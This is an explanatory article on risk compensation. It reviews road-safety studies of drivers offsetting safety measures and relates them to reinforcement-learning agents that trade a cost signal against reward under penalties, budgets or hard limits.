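# Risk compensation in learned agents that trade safety against reward

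## What is risk compensation, and what does it mean for an agent to trade safety against reward?

Risk compensation means taking more risk when one is, or feels, better protected. The idea comes from road safety and has since spread to medicine, sport and climate policy. It is also relevant to robots and software agents, which engineers now train to earn as much reward as they can while keeping accidents down. Like a driver, such an agent can often gain by giving up some safety to go faster.

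If a car gets better brakes and its driver changes nothing, it stops sooner and crashes less. But the driver can also go faster or follow the next car more closely, keeping the same margin as before. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, expected drivers to make this second choice. They described drivers as holding a constant ratio between the open road ahead and the shorter distance the car needs to stop. Better brakes reduce that distance, "but the driver soon learns this new zone" and leaves only the same relative margin. They concluded in a footnote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving any safer.

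Suppose a warehouse robot gets better brakes. It learned to drive by trial and error, earning points for each delivery and losing points for each collision. If it has stopped learning, it will keep choosing the same speeds in the same situations, and its owner keeps the added safety. If it is still learning, it can learn that driving fast now causes fewer collisions. Whether it then speeds up, and by how much, depends on how its designers included collisions in its objective.

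### What counts as compensation

James Hedlund, lecturing to injury-prevention specialists in 2000, described risk compensation theory as the claim that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The legal scholar Kristen Underhill, in *Risk-Taking and Rulemaking* (2013), treats this as a conversion of value. Fast driving has benefits and precautions have drawbacks, so a person with a new protection may trade part of the added safety for something they want more, such as an earlier arrival. The trade depends on how much protection the person believes they have, and that belief may be inaccurate.

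People can also compensate for less protection by taking more care. Writing on Econlib in 2023, the economist David Henderson recalled driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his seven-year-old daughter asked to unbuckle her seat belt to reach for a book. He agreed, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely.

Many behaviour changes that follow a safety measure are not risk compensation. Traffic researchers use the wider term "behavioural adaptation" for unplanned changes in behaviour that follow a change to the road system, some of which make people safer. For example, a cyclist who puts on a helmet may start thinking about crashes and slow down. Underhill also distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, in which a person stops caring about the risk. Someone who feels free to eat more sweets because they drink diet soda is compensating, while someone who eats more because weight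 gain now seems unavoidable is disinhibited.

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, objected to the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has established one. Accident records show only that a safety measure helped less than engineers expected. Cars with anti-lock brakes, for instance, might crash more often because riskier drivers choose to buy them. Evans preferred the neutral term "human behavior feedback". The objection is fair for accident statistics, and it is a good reason to measure an offset separately from explaining it. The explanation should be easier to check for a trained agent, since its designers wrote the objective and can rerun the training.

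The concept closest to risk compensation is moral hazard. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard* quotes the economist Paul Krugman's definition, in which one person chooses the level of risk and another pays for any bad outcome. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) recounts that writers at the time disagreed about whether it meant carelessness or the deliberate burning of insured property. Economists later settled on using it for undetected changes in behaviour that insurance causes or makes worse. A standard example is an owner who skips an expensive fire-protection system because the building is insured.

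Insurance shifts the financial loss from a fire to the insurer without making the fire less likely, whereas a driver with better brakes would still be hurt in a crash. Underhill therefore classes the kind of moral hazard that insurance creates as a subtype of risk compensation, one that requires a perceived chance to shift financial losses to a third party. The distinction can blur, because a driver who speeds up also endangers pedestrians.

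Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that if software can easily undo an AI agent's mistakes, developers may loosen the checks on whether an action matches what the user wanted. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured it. They treat moral hazard and risk compensation as the same effect, but in their scenario the developer gets the convenience while another party bears the burden of the constant rollbacks, so it is moral hazard in the strict sense. The agent has no losses of its own to shift, and its only stake in an accident is whatever number its designers assign to it.

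Compensation may offset only part of the safety gain. Two well-known works encouraged the view that it offsets all of it. Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that American car-safety rules had not lowered road deaths, and Gerald Wilde theorised that people steer towards a target level of risk, as the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) summarises. Underhill calls complete offset a misunderstanding of the theory, which predicts that people will take more risk only as far as they have the opportunity and motive to do so.

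Henderson reaches the same conclusion from the law of demand. When a good becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but they spend more on it in total only if demand is sensitive enough to price. If expected injuries are treated as the price of speed, better brakes lower that price, and drivers may well drive faster and still have fewer injuries.

### The offset share

The offset share is the part of an expected safety gain that changed behaviour gives back:

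offset share = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ fall expected if behaviour stayed the same)

Suppose a road system produces 100 injuries a year, and engineers calculate that better brakes would bring the number down to 60 if everyone drove as before. The expected fall is 40. The number actually drops to 70, a fall of 30. The offset share is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, so drivers gave back a quarter of the gain and kept the rest. Other outcomes from the same starting point give these values:

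| Injuries after the change | Actual fall | Offset share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −0.25 | People became more careful as well |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | The full expected gain |
| 70 | 30 | 0.25 | Part of the gain lost |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | All of the gain lost |
| 110 | −10 | 1.25 | More harm than before |

Evans uses the same measure with the sign reversed, so the actual safety change equals (1 + f) times the expected change and the offset share is −f. Evans placed real traffic measures in all five of these ranges, some with a question mark, and thought an offset of exactly zero was almost impossible for any measure that road users notice. Protection that most people do not know about, such as the guard beams inside car doors, would come closest to zero.

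The share depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the engineers had predicted 50 injuries instead of 60, the same 70 injuries would give a share of 0.4, even with no change in how people drove. The share also counts only harm. Henderson, who attended the Los Angeles workshop where Peltzman first presented the 1975 results, argued at the time that more intense driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. A share of 1 therefore means that the safety measure failed to reduce harm, but drivers could still be better or worse off.

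### Reward, cost and the price between them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives information about its situation, takes an action, and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions, which in most current systems is represented by a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return over many runs.

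An agent trained only on reward will run into things if that is quicker. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, called the cost, which represents harm. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated training environments, a robot earns reward for tasks such as reaching a goal or pressing a button, and every collision with clutter adds to a cost that the software tracks separately.

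Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The standard problem, which researchers call a constrained Markov decision process, is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, or budget, which is the largest average cost the designers allow. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form partly to convenience. Cost adds up over a run just as reward does, so the mathematics built for one also works for the other.

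A common way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual expression, the Lagrangian:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. If a faster route earns 6 more units of reward and causes 2 more units of cost, taking it gives a net gain of 2 at λ = 2 but a net loss of 2 at λ = 4. For any given λ, the term λd is constant and does not affect which policy is best, so the agent in effect maximises reward minus λ times cost.

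On a graph of the highest return that any policy can reach at each level of cost, the slope of the curve shows how much extra return one more unit of cost allows. Where the curve flattens steadily, an agent penalized λ per unit of cost does best by accepting more cost until the slope falls to λ. Spoor and colleagues traced such curves for eight simulated tasks by training agents at 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10. The shape varied between tasks and along single curves, so tightening the cost limit by the same amount could reduce return a lot in one region and very little in another.

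### A price, a budget or a hard limit

Safety can enter an agent's objective in three ways, and OpenAI's example of a self-driving car shows the difference between two of them. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designers of a fixed-penalty agent set the fine, λ, before training and never change it. This doesn't cap the number of collisions, so if the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving earns the most reward.

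For a budget agent, the designers instead choose the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine, λ, until the car meets that rate. The simplest rule subtracts the limit from the average cost, multiplies the difference by a small constant, and adds the result to λ. λ therefore rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, though it can't drop below zero. If the limit is 25, the average cost is 35 and the constant is 0.01, λ rises by 0.1 before the agent trains further.

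*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control system whose setpoint is the cost limit, like the temperature set on a thermostat. The simple rule responds slowly, so costs can overshoot the limit and swing around it for much of training. Stooke and colleagues therefore made λ also respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast cost is changing.

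A cost limit is binding if the agent would exceed it without the penalty. Otherwise it is slack, and λ falls to zero and the agent pursues only reward. When the limit binds, there is in theory a value of λ at which a fixed penalty and a budget lead to the same behaviour. Two cars trained in these two ways would be indistinguishable until something changed and the budgeted car's penalty adjusted.

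Both arrangements work with averages. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, explicitly warns that its cost limit does not guarantee a cost below the limit on every run. A robot with a limit of 10 that finishes nine runs at a cost of 0 and the tenth at 100 averages exactly 10, so it meets the limit.

A hard limit forbids an action or a state outright, so the agent cannot accept a violation in exchange for more reward. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines a function h that is positive in any state that breaks the rule, and requires h to stay at or below zero at every step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes instantaneous constraints like this one, which apply at each moment, from cumulative constraints, which apply to a total or a mean.

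Hard limits are not always available. Stooke and colleagues give the example of wear and tear on a robot's parts, where it may be impossible to say in advance which movements to forbid. The agent then has to learn from the cost signal which movements cause damage.

A middle option is to limit the probability that a run contains any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a budget can enforce this limit if the cost is chosen suitably. If we ignore the lower weight on later steps, the budget keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per run below a small number, such as 0.05. Every run that goes wrong contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability that a run goes wrong is at most 5%. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the budget if its bad runs are rare but each contain many unsafe steps.

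### More safety and more reward

An agent may also take more risks when the reward for a task increases. Suppose the warehouse leaves the robot's brakes alone and doubles the points for each delivery. Any extra collisions would not be risk compensation, since nothing has become safer, but they would result from the same trade between reward and safety. Underhill credits John Adams, who refined Wilde's theory, with the observation that people's propensity to take risks also changes with the potential rewards.

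A learning agent can respond differently to better safety equipment and to higher rewards. If a binding constraint limits its average safety cost, better brakes give it room to speed up. When its rewards double, however, the Lagrange multiplier on that cost can rise to keep the average at the limit. If the agent instead faces a fixed penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty.

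## Do safer cars make people drive more dangerously?

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features. According to Henderson on Econlib, these included seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Sam Peltzman found that these rules had not lowered road deaths and argued that drivers had responded to them by taking more risk. Researchers have argued about the size of that response ever since.

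### Peltzman's forecast and its critics

Nobody can count the deaths that would have happened without the rules, so Peltzman had to estimate them. He used equations that related the death rate to economic and other conditions to predict the rate for the years after the rules came in. If the actual rate was lower, the difference was the benefit of the rules. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a later interview with Chris Strong, Peltzman recalled that his research assistant could find no difference. They looked further and concluded that the rules had caused more accidents but milder ones, so about the same number of drivers were killed.

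Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarised the result a little differently. In this version, the rules protected people inside cars, but additional deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists cancelled the gain. In both versions, total deaths did not fall. A seat belt does not protect pedestrians, so if belted drivers go faster, they may still be safer than before while everyone around them is worse off. The offset share can therefore be much smaller for car occupants than for all road users.

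Peltzman's result depends entirely on his forecast. H. C. Joksch rebuilt the equations for *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) and found them too unstable, in his view, to be useful for prediction. He also thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. A second set of equations, which did not rely on trends over time, gave different results for several important factors.

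Robertson objected mainly to Peltzman's treatment of deaths outside cars, which lumped together road users whose numbers were changing for different reasons. If more people ride motorcycles, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers behave the same. Robertson changed the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and removed measures he considered distorting. He then found that regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants and had not affected pedestrian deaths. He saw no evidence that people drove the regulated cars more dangerously.

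He returned to the question with much more detailed data in *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), which covered 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for the type and age of each vehicle, he associated the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account implies they should have had more.

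Economists who re-estimated the effect disagreed about its size. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but thought the engineering benefits were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found little or none. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, came closer to Peltzman. They judged the offset large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely, and expected compulsory restraints combined with higher speed limits to save few lives.

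It is unsurprising that competent analysts got such different answers. A national series has only one death rate a year, and incomes, roads, cars and the age of drivers all changed over the same years. A small difference in how an analyst treats any of these can change the forecast by as much as the effect under study.

Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it, but he still thinks it gave a provocative answer to a good question. He says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only how large the response is in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson also rejected the theory of driver behaviour.

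### Two theories of the driver

Peltzman's driver weighs time against danger. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber and give a simple version of it. Leaving aside income and the price of the safety equipment, the driver picks the speed s that makes this quantity as large as possible:

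V(s) − P(s) × L(s)

V(s) is the value of driving at that speed, mostly time saved. P(s) is the probability of a crash that causes injury, and L(s) is the driver's loss from such a crash.

Suppose driving at normal speed saves $5 worth of time on a trip and has an expected crash cost of $4, while driving fast saves $7 and has an expected crash cost of $7. The driver gains $1 at normal speed and nothing by driving fast, so they drive at normal speed. An airbag that halves both crash costs raises the gain to $3 at normal speed and $3.50 for driving fast, so the driver speeds up. Expected harm would have fallen from $4 to $2 at normal speed, but it falls only to $3.50. Faster driving cancels $1.50 of the $2 reduction, so the offset share is 0.75. If the airbag had cut crash costs by only a quarter, the driver would have stayed at normal speed and the share would have been 0.

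So this theory doesn't determine the offset share, which has to be measured. Winston and colleagues point out that a driver with an airbag might take all of the benefit as safety, all of it as faster driving, or some of each, and could even end up less safe than before. The calculation also leaves out anyone the driver might hit.

Wilde's theory, which he called risk homeostasis, is much stricter. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) summarises it as the claim that people adopt a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to stay there. John Adams, a geographer at University College London, compared the mechanism to a thermostat. In the example above, Wilde's driver would speed up until the expected harm was back at $4, however little time that saved. The target works rather like the cost limit of a budget agent. Under this theory,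 better equipment cannot lower the accident toll for long, and only a change in how much risk people want can do so.

Risk homeostasis is easier to test than Peltzman's theory because it is stricter. It requires an offset share of 1 for every measure that doesn't change the target level of risk. This includes changes that make travel more dangerous, such as a move to smaller cars to save fuel, an example Leonard Evans gives on his website, Science Serving Society. If the theory were right, people in smaller cars would drive carefully enough to cancel all the extra danger. Evans compared predictions of this kind with crash data and rejected the theory. The wide spread of offsets in his review of traffic measures also counts against it.

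Wilde's defence was that the theory describes a whole population's accident losses over the long run, per head or per hour, and not the deaths per mile that follow a single safety measure. The choice of unit affects the conclusion. Cohen and Einav show that between 1983 and 1997 about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles in the United States and about 5,000 outside them, with no clear trend in either number. Deaths per mile fell steadily over the same period, and because the population was growing, deaths per head fell too, so the flat totals do not show that people kept their risk constant. A defender of homeostasis can answer that Americans had come to want less risk. But unless someone measures the target level of risk separately from the accidents, that answer fits any accident figures and the theory cannot explain them.

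### Seat-belt laws

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts offer a better test than Peltzman's, because American states passed them at different times. New York was the first, in December 1984, and within about a decade every state except New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav could compare states with and without a law in the same year, controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. They also had surveys of how many people wore belts.

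They looked separately at deaths inside and outside vehicles. A belt can save a car occupant directly, but it can affect a pedestrian or cyclist only through the way the wearer drives. If belts encourage careless driving, deaths outside vehicles should rise with belt use.

Using only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced, Cohen and Einav estimated that a 1% rise in belt use cut deaths among vehicle occupants by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other road users. A simple comparison between states can mislead because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. This may explain why states with higher belt use had more deaths in both groups. When Cohen and Einav accounted for lasting differences between states, the association between belt use and deaths outside vehicles turned slightly negative.

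An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real, but the 95% interval indicates how large it could plausibly be. At the upper end of that interval, a 1% rise in belt use would raise deaths outside vehicles by about 0.2%. Those deaths are only about a seventh as numerous as deaths inside vehicles, so the increase would offset roughly a fifth of the lives that belts save inside. A complete offset through harm to pedestrians and cyclists, the pattern that Robertson attributed to Peltzman's results, is well outside this range.

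One result still fits the idea that safer cars lead to more dangerous driving. In one version of the analysis, seat belt laws were associated with about 8% more deaths among people outside vehicles in states with primary enforcement, where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The association disappears in another version that measures deaths on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one. Cohen and Einav could not explain the result, but doubted that careless driving caused it, because they found no such link between these deaths and belt use itself.

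Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to primary enforcement. Primary enforcement was associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. Most estimates of the change in deaths among people outside vehicles were close to zero. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked the switch to primary enforcement with more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Drivers may therefore have compensated somewhat, at least in the larger states, but not enough to offset the lives saved.

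Those savings were smaller than the federal government had expected. It forecast 5,536 fewer deaths a year if belt use rose from 68% to 90%, whereas Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, the offset share would be between 0.5 and 0.7. However, Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the government's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of use on the road generally. If the forecast was too high, much of the apparent offset reflects the forecast error rather than riskier driving.

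### Airbags and anti-lock brakes

State totals cannot show which drivers bought the safer cars, so Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were still spreading through the car market. During that time, about 270 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag, and about as many switched to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers had accident records for every driver, including those who never crashed. They estimated the choice of equipment and the risk of an accident together in case careful people were more likely to buy safety equipment, and their results suggest they were.

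Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded enough of the added safety for quicker trips to offset the modest technical benefits of both devices.

The data are too limited to support that strong a conclusion. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the probability of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, which is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. Winston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot rule out partial or complete offsetting, but it is also possible that there was none.

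The benchmark is also uncertain. The same footnote compares the 20% with an official forecast that airbags would prevent up to 40% of these injuries, which gives an offset share of 0.5. But earlier in the paper, the official forecast is a 20% reduction in injuries, and the 40% refers to deaths. With a forecast of 20%, the offset share would be 0. Nobody recorded how fast these people drove, so the faster driving is inferred from the lack of a clear enough fall in accidents.

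### Driver assistance in Texas

Twenty years later, two of the same economists worked on a far larger study of a newer kind of protection, driver-assistance systems (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026, *AI at the Wheel*). These systems can brake automatically before a collision, keep a set distance from the car ahead, and warn the driver when the car is drifting from its lane or a vehicle is in the blind spot. An airbag limits injury in a crash, whereas these systems try to prevent the crash.

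The data covered every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, linked to every accident with a police report. The researchers used each car's identification number to work out its exact version, or trim. Carmakers usually introduced driver assistance in a model's more expensive trims first. For example, the top trim of the Acura MDX got it in the 2015 model year, the middle trim in 2018, and the basic trim not at all in the period studied. Cars in the top trim may always have had fewer accidents because different people buy them. The researchers therefore looked at whether the gap in accidents between the trims changed from the 2014 cars to the 2015 cars, and repeated the comparison across 6,268 combinations of model, trim and model year.

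Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. For fatal multi-vehicle accidents, the estimated change was close to zero, with a margin of error from 22% fewer to 28% more. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that driver assistance helps a car avoid hitting others but does much less to prevent it from being hit, especially while few other cars have it.

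These are net effects, so they already include any additional accidents caused by drivers with automatic braking texting more or watching the road less closely, and any accidents avoided because a warning made drivers more attentive. Drivers could also offset the added safety by driving further, which gives them more chances to crash. The researchers checked for this using odometer readings from the annual emissions tests that Texas requires in its 14 largest counties, and found no significant change in distance driven.

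The comparison fails if safer drivers switched to the top trim just when driver assistance arrived. Maheshri and colleagues argue that people choose a trim for many reasons, such as leather seats, so one safety feature is unlikely to change who buys that trim. Data on more than 200,000 owners mostly support this argument. When driver assistance became available, nearly all buyer characteristics changed by less than 5%. Households that bought cars with driver assistance early also had about the same crash rate before the purchase as those that bought them later.

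The benefit was smallest in the first model year with driver assistance and larger in later ones. Carmakers may have improved the systems, or drivers may have learned to use them better. The pattern is weak evidence against drivers growing careless as they come to rely on the systems. Such carelessness might shrink the benefit over time, but the data compare cars from different model years, not the same driver over several years.

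We can't calculate an offset share from these results, because the researchers did not estimate what the systems would have achieved if drivers had behaved as before. The share would be 0 if engineers had expected 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents, and 0.5 if they had expected 28% fewer. However, drivers cannot have offset the whole benefit, because accidents fell on real roads, where drivers were free to respond as they liked.

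### Why crash records can hide compensation

Most research on car safety uses police accident reports or tests on tracks and in laboratories. Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that neither can show whether people offset a safety measure by driving more dangerously.

Police reports include only people who crashed. From them a researcher can estimate the probability that a crash kills someone, which is related to the overall risk of death in a simple way:

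probability of death in a crash = probability of a fatal crash ÷ probability of any crash

A safety device may change both probabilities on the right. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 drivers without belts, 1,000 crash in a year and 100 of those die. Another 100,000 drivers wear belts and, feeling safer, drive faster, so 1,500 crash and 75 die. Deaths are a quarter lower in the belted group, but the death rate among those who crash is half as high, at 5% instead of 10%. Someone who saw only the police reports might therefore conclude that belts halve the danger. If the belted drivers had driven like the unbelted ones, 1,000 would have crashed and 50 would have died, so the offset share is 0.5. A researcher can't detect this offset from crash records alone, because they don't show how many drivers did not crash.

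Controlled tests have a different weakness, which is that they leave out the trade between time and danger that might lead to compensation. Crash-test dummies don't choose their speed. People in simulators do, but they risk neither injury nor money by driving badly and have no real reason to hurry. Maheshri and Winston add that better statistical methods are unlikely to fix the problems with individual crash data, because almost anything that predicts whether a person uses a safety device also reflects how cautious that person is.

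Dismissing crash tests altogether goes too far, because they measure something close to the expected fall in the offset formula. But it is a mistake to treat their results as a forecast of what will happen on the road.

Maheshri and Winston compare studies of seat belts to show how much the method matters. Crash tests and crash records mostly suggest that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find reductions nearer 10% or less. They attribute much of the difference to compensation and to careful people being more likely to wear belts. They acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but they understate how much this matters. The large figures measure the effect of putting on a belt, and the small ones measure the effect of passing a belt law in a state where many people either wore belts already or still don't wear them.

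Cohen and Einav's figures allow a fairer comparison. Before a belt law, 31% of people wore belts on average, and a law with primary enforcement raised that by 22 percentage points. If a belt reduces the wearer's risk of death by 45%, the middle of the laboratory range, and nothing else changes, occupant deaths should fall by about 11%. They fell by about 6%, or by 9% in the longest series that Anderson and colleagues used, so the offset share is between 0.2 and 0.5. Under secondary enforcement, where police may fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, belt use rose by 11 points. Deaths should then have fallen by just under 6% but fell by 4%, so the offset share is about 0.3.

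Even these shares may overstate the change in driving. Cautious people are the most likely to obey a new seat belt law, and they seldom crash, so the law would save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drove differently. The lack of a clear rise in deaths outside vehicles also suggests that riskier driving accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The argument about crash records seriously weakens older studies that compare belted and unbelted people within the same set of crashes. It applies less to Robertson's 1981 study, which related occupant deaths to the distance that cars travelled. The airbag study included drivers who never crashed, but it identified the effect of airbags partly from whether a driver had previously owned a car with one, and cautious people are more likely to have done so. Maheshri and Winston, who both worked on that study, now distrust this kind of evidence.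 The criticism doesn't apply to Peltzman's study, because his totals included every death, whoever caused it. The problem with his study is still its unstable forecast.

The table lists the offset shares implied by these studies. Where a study has a conclusion but no usable forecast, the last column shows a range based on that conclusion.

| Study | Protection and harm | Expected fall | Actual fall | Offset share |
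|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | 1960s car rules, road deaths | Some fall | None | About 1 |
| Robertson | 1960s car rules, road deaths | No figure | Deaths fell | About 0 |
| Crandall and Graham | Car-safety rules, road deaths | No figure | Deaths fell | Above 0, well below 1 |
| Garbacz | Car-safety rules, road deaths | No figure | Deaths fell | About 0 |
| Chirinko and Harper | Car-safety rules, road deaths | No figure | Small fall | Between 0 and 1, imprecise |
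| Cohen and Einav, federal forecast | Belt use up from 68% to 90%, road deaths | 5,536 a year | 1,500 to 3,000 a year | 0.5 to 0.7, probably too high |
| Cohen and Einav, laboratory benchmark | Belt law with secondary enforcement, occupant deaths | 6% | 4% | 0.3 |
| Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues | Belt law with primary enforcement, occupant deaths | 11% | 6 to 9% | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Winston and colleagues | Airbags, evident injuries or worse | 20% or 40% | 20%, very uncertain | 0 or 0.5, very uncertain |
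| Maheshri and colleagues | Driver assistance, all accidents | No figure | 11 to 14% | Below 1 |

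## What makes people compensate more or less?

The road studies give offset shares from about 0 to about 1, so how much safety people give back must depend on something besides the protection itself. Hedlund proposed four conditions, which Vrolix (2006) sets out as a "compensation index" in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. People compensate only if they notice the safety measure, if it affects them, if they have a motive for riskier behaviour, and if they are free to change what they do. A driver with better brakes can meet all four, but a passenger with a better seat belt can't meet the last, because the passenger doesn't choose the speed.

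The traffic researcher Rune Elvik, whose list Vrolix also gives, further predicted that people would compensate more when the engineering gain is large, when the measure prevents crashes instead of making them milder, and when they had already adapted to the danger. For example, a driver who slows down for a narrow road can speed up again when the authorities widen it.

### Noticing the protection

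Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich in the early 1980s, in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant.

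According to Vrolix, later observations showed that drivers with anti-lock brakes took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, drove faster and forced other road users into more sudden evasive moves. In a further year of accident records, cars with and without the brakes had about the same number of accidents overall, but the cars that had them had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating the brakes in certain conditions. Assuming the brakes would have prevented some accidents if drivers had not changed their behaviour, the best estimate of the offset share is about 1 or slightly more.

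Taxi drivers in Oslo showed a similar but milder pattern. In video recordings on the road to the airport, those with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead at 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the rest. At 90 km/h, that is a gap of 55 metres instead of 70. The drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so those who like to follow closely may have chosen cars with anti-lock brakes.

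An American experiment found no such effect. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent ordinary drivers one of six instrumented cars for two months, with anti-lock brakes working in one month and conventional brakes in the other. The type of brake made no significant difference to speed, following distance, acceleration, lane changes or overtaking. The instruments detected the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so they were sensitive enough to detect a change in driving style.

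Hedlund's first condition offers a plausible explanation. In a 1998 national telephone survey, most American drivers had heard of anti-lock brakes, but many did not know what they did or whether their own car had them. A taxi driver spends the whole working day in one car and has far more opportunity to learn how it stops. Vrolix describes a Canadian track experiment with 81 people that tested this more directly. After experiencing the extra control that anti-lock brakes give, participants drove faster through a curve, accelerated harder and braked with more force than participants who had not experienced it. Taxi drivers may also have more to gain from a quick trip than someone commuting in a borrowed car, so the contrast between Munich and the American study doesn't isolate knowledge as the cause.

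People may also need to feel a change in protection to compensate for it, not just have the protection. Streff (1986), in *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, asked 56 students to drive a go-kart around an oval clay track for two sets of 15 laps. One group wore a seat belt throughout, and another never wore one. A third group put the belt on after the first 15 laps, and the fourth took it off.

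In the first set, belted students drove no faster than unbelted ones. Everyone sped up with practice in the second set, but students who had just put on a belt sped up significantly more than those who had worn one all along. Streff concluded that a belt makes people feel safer when they can compare wearing it with going without. If so, a study that compares belted people with a separate group of unbelted people can miss the effect.

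However, the students who took their belts off did not slow down, even though they reported feeling less safe. The result for those who put belts on is also weaker than it looks. *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (Jackson, 1991) reanalysed the lap times and found that this group was already much slower than the other unbelted group in the first set. On Streff's graph they were the slowest group in both sets. The gap narrowed in the second, but slow drivers have more room to improve. Students who wore belts in the first set also rated the kart as more comfortable, and comfort was associated with faster laps, so the belt may have helped them drive faster by holding them in the seat.

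A Dutch follow-up used real cars on a 105 km motorway route. In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, Scott Geller, who supervised Streff's work, recounts that when people who didn't usually wear a seat belt wore one at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed more closely, changed lanes at higher speed and braked later for obstacles. The study compared the same people with and without a belt, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the result. But the drivers knew that an experimenter was watching and had asked them to do something unusual. Seat-belt laws have produced no clear rise in deaths outside vehicles, so any change in driving on ordinary roads is probably smaller than in the study or fades with habit.

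The same condition works in reverse when danger becomes more noticeable. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, and deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply. Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their earlier level over about a year. The usual explanation is that drivers felt at greater risk and took extra care until driving on the right became familiar.

### When the protection doesn't affect the danger

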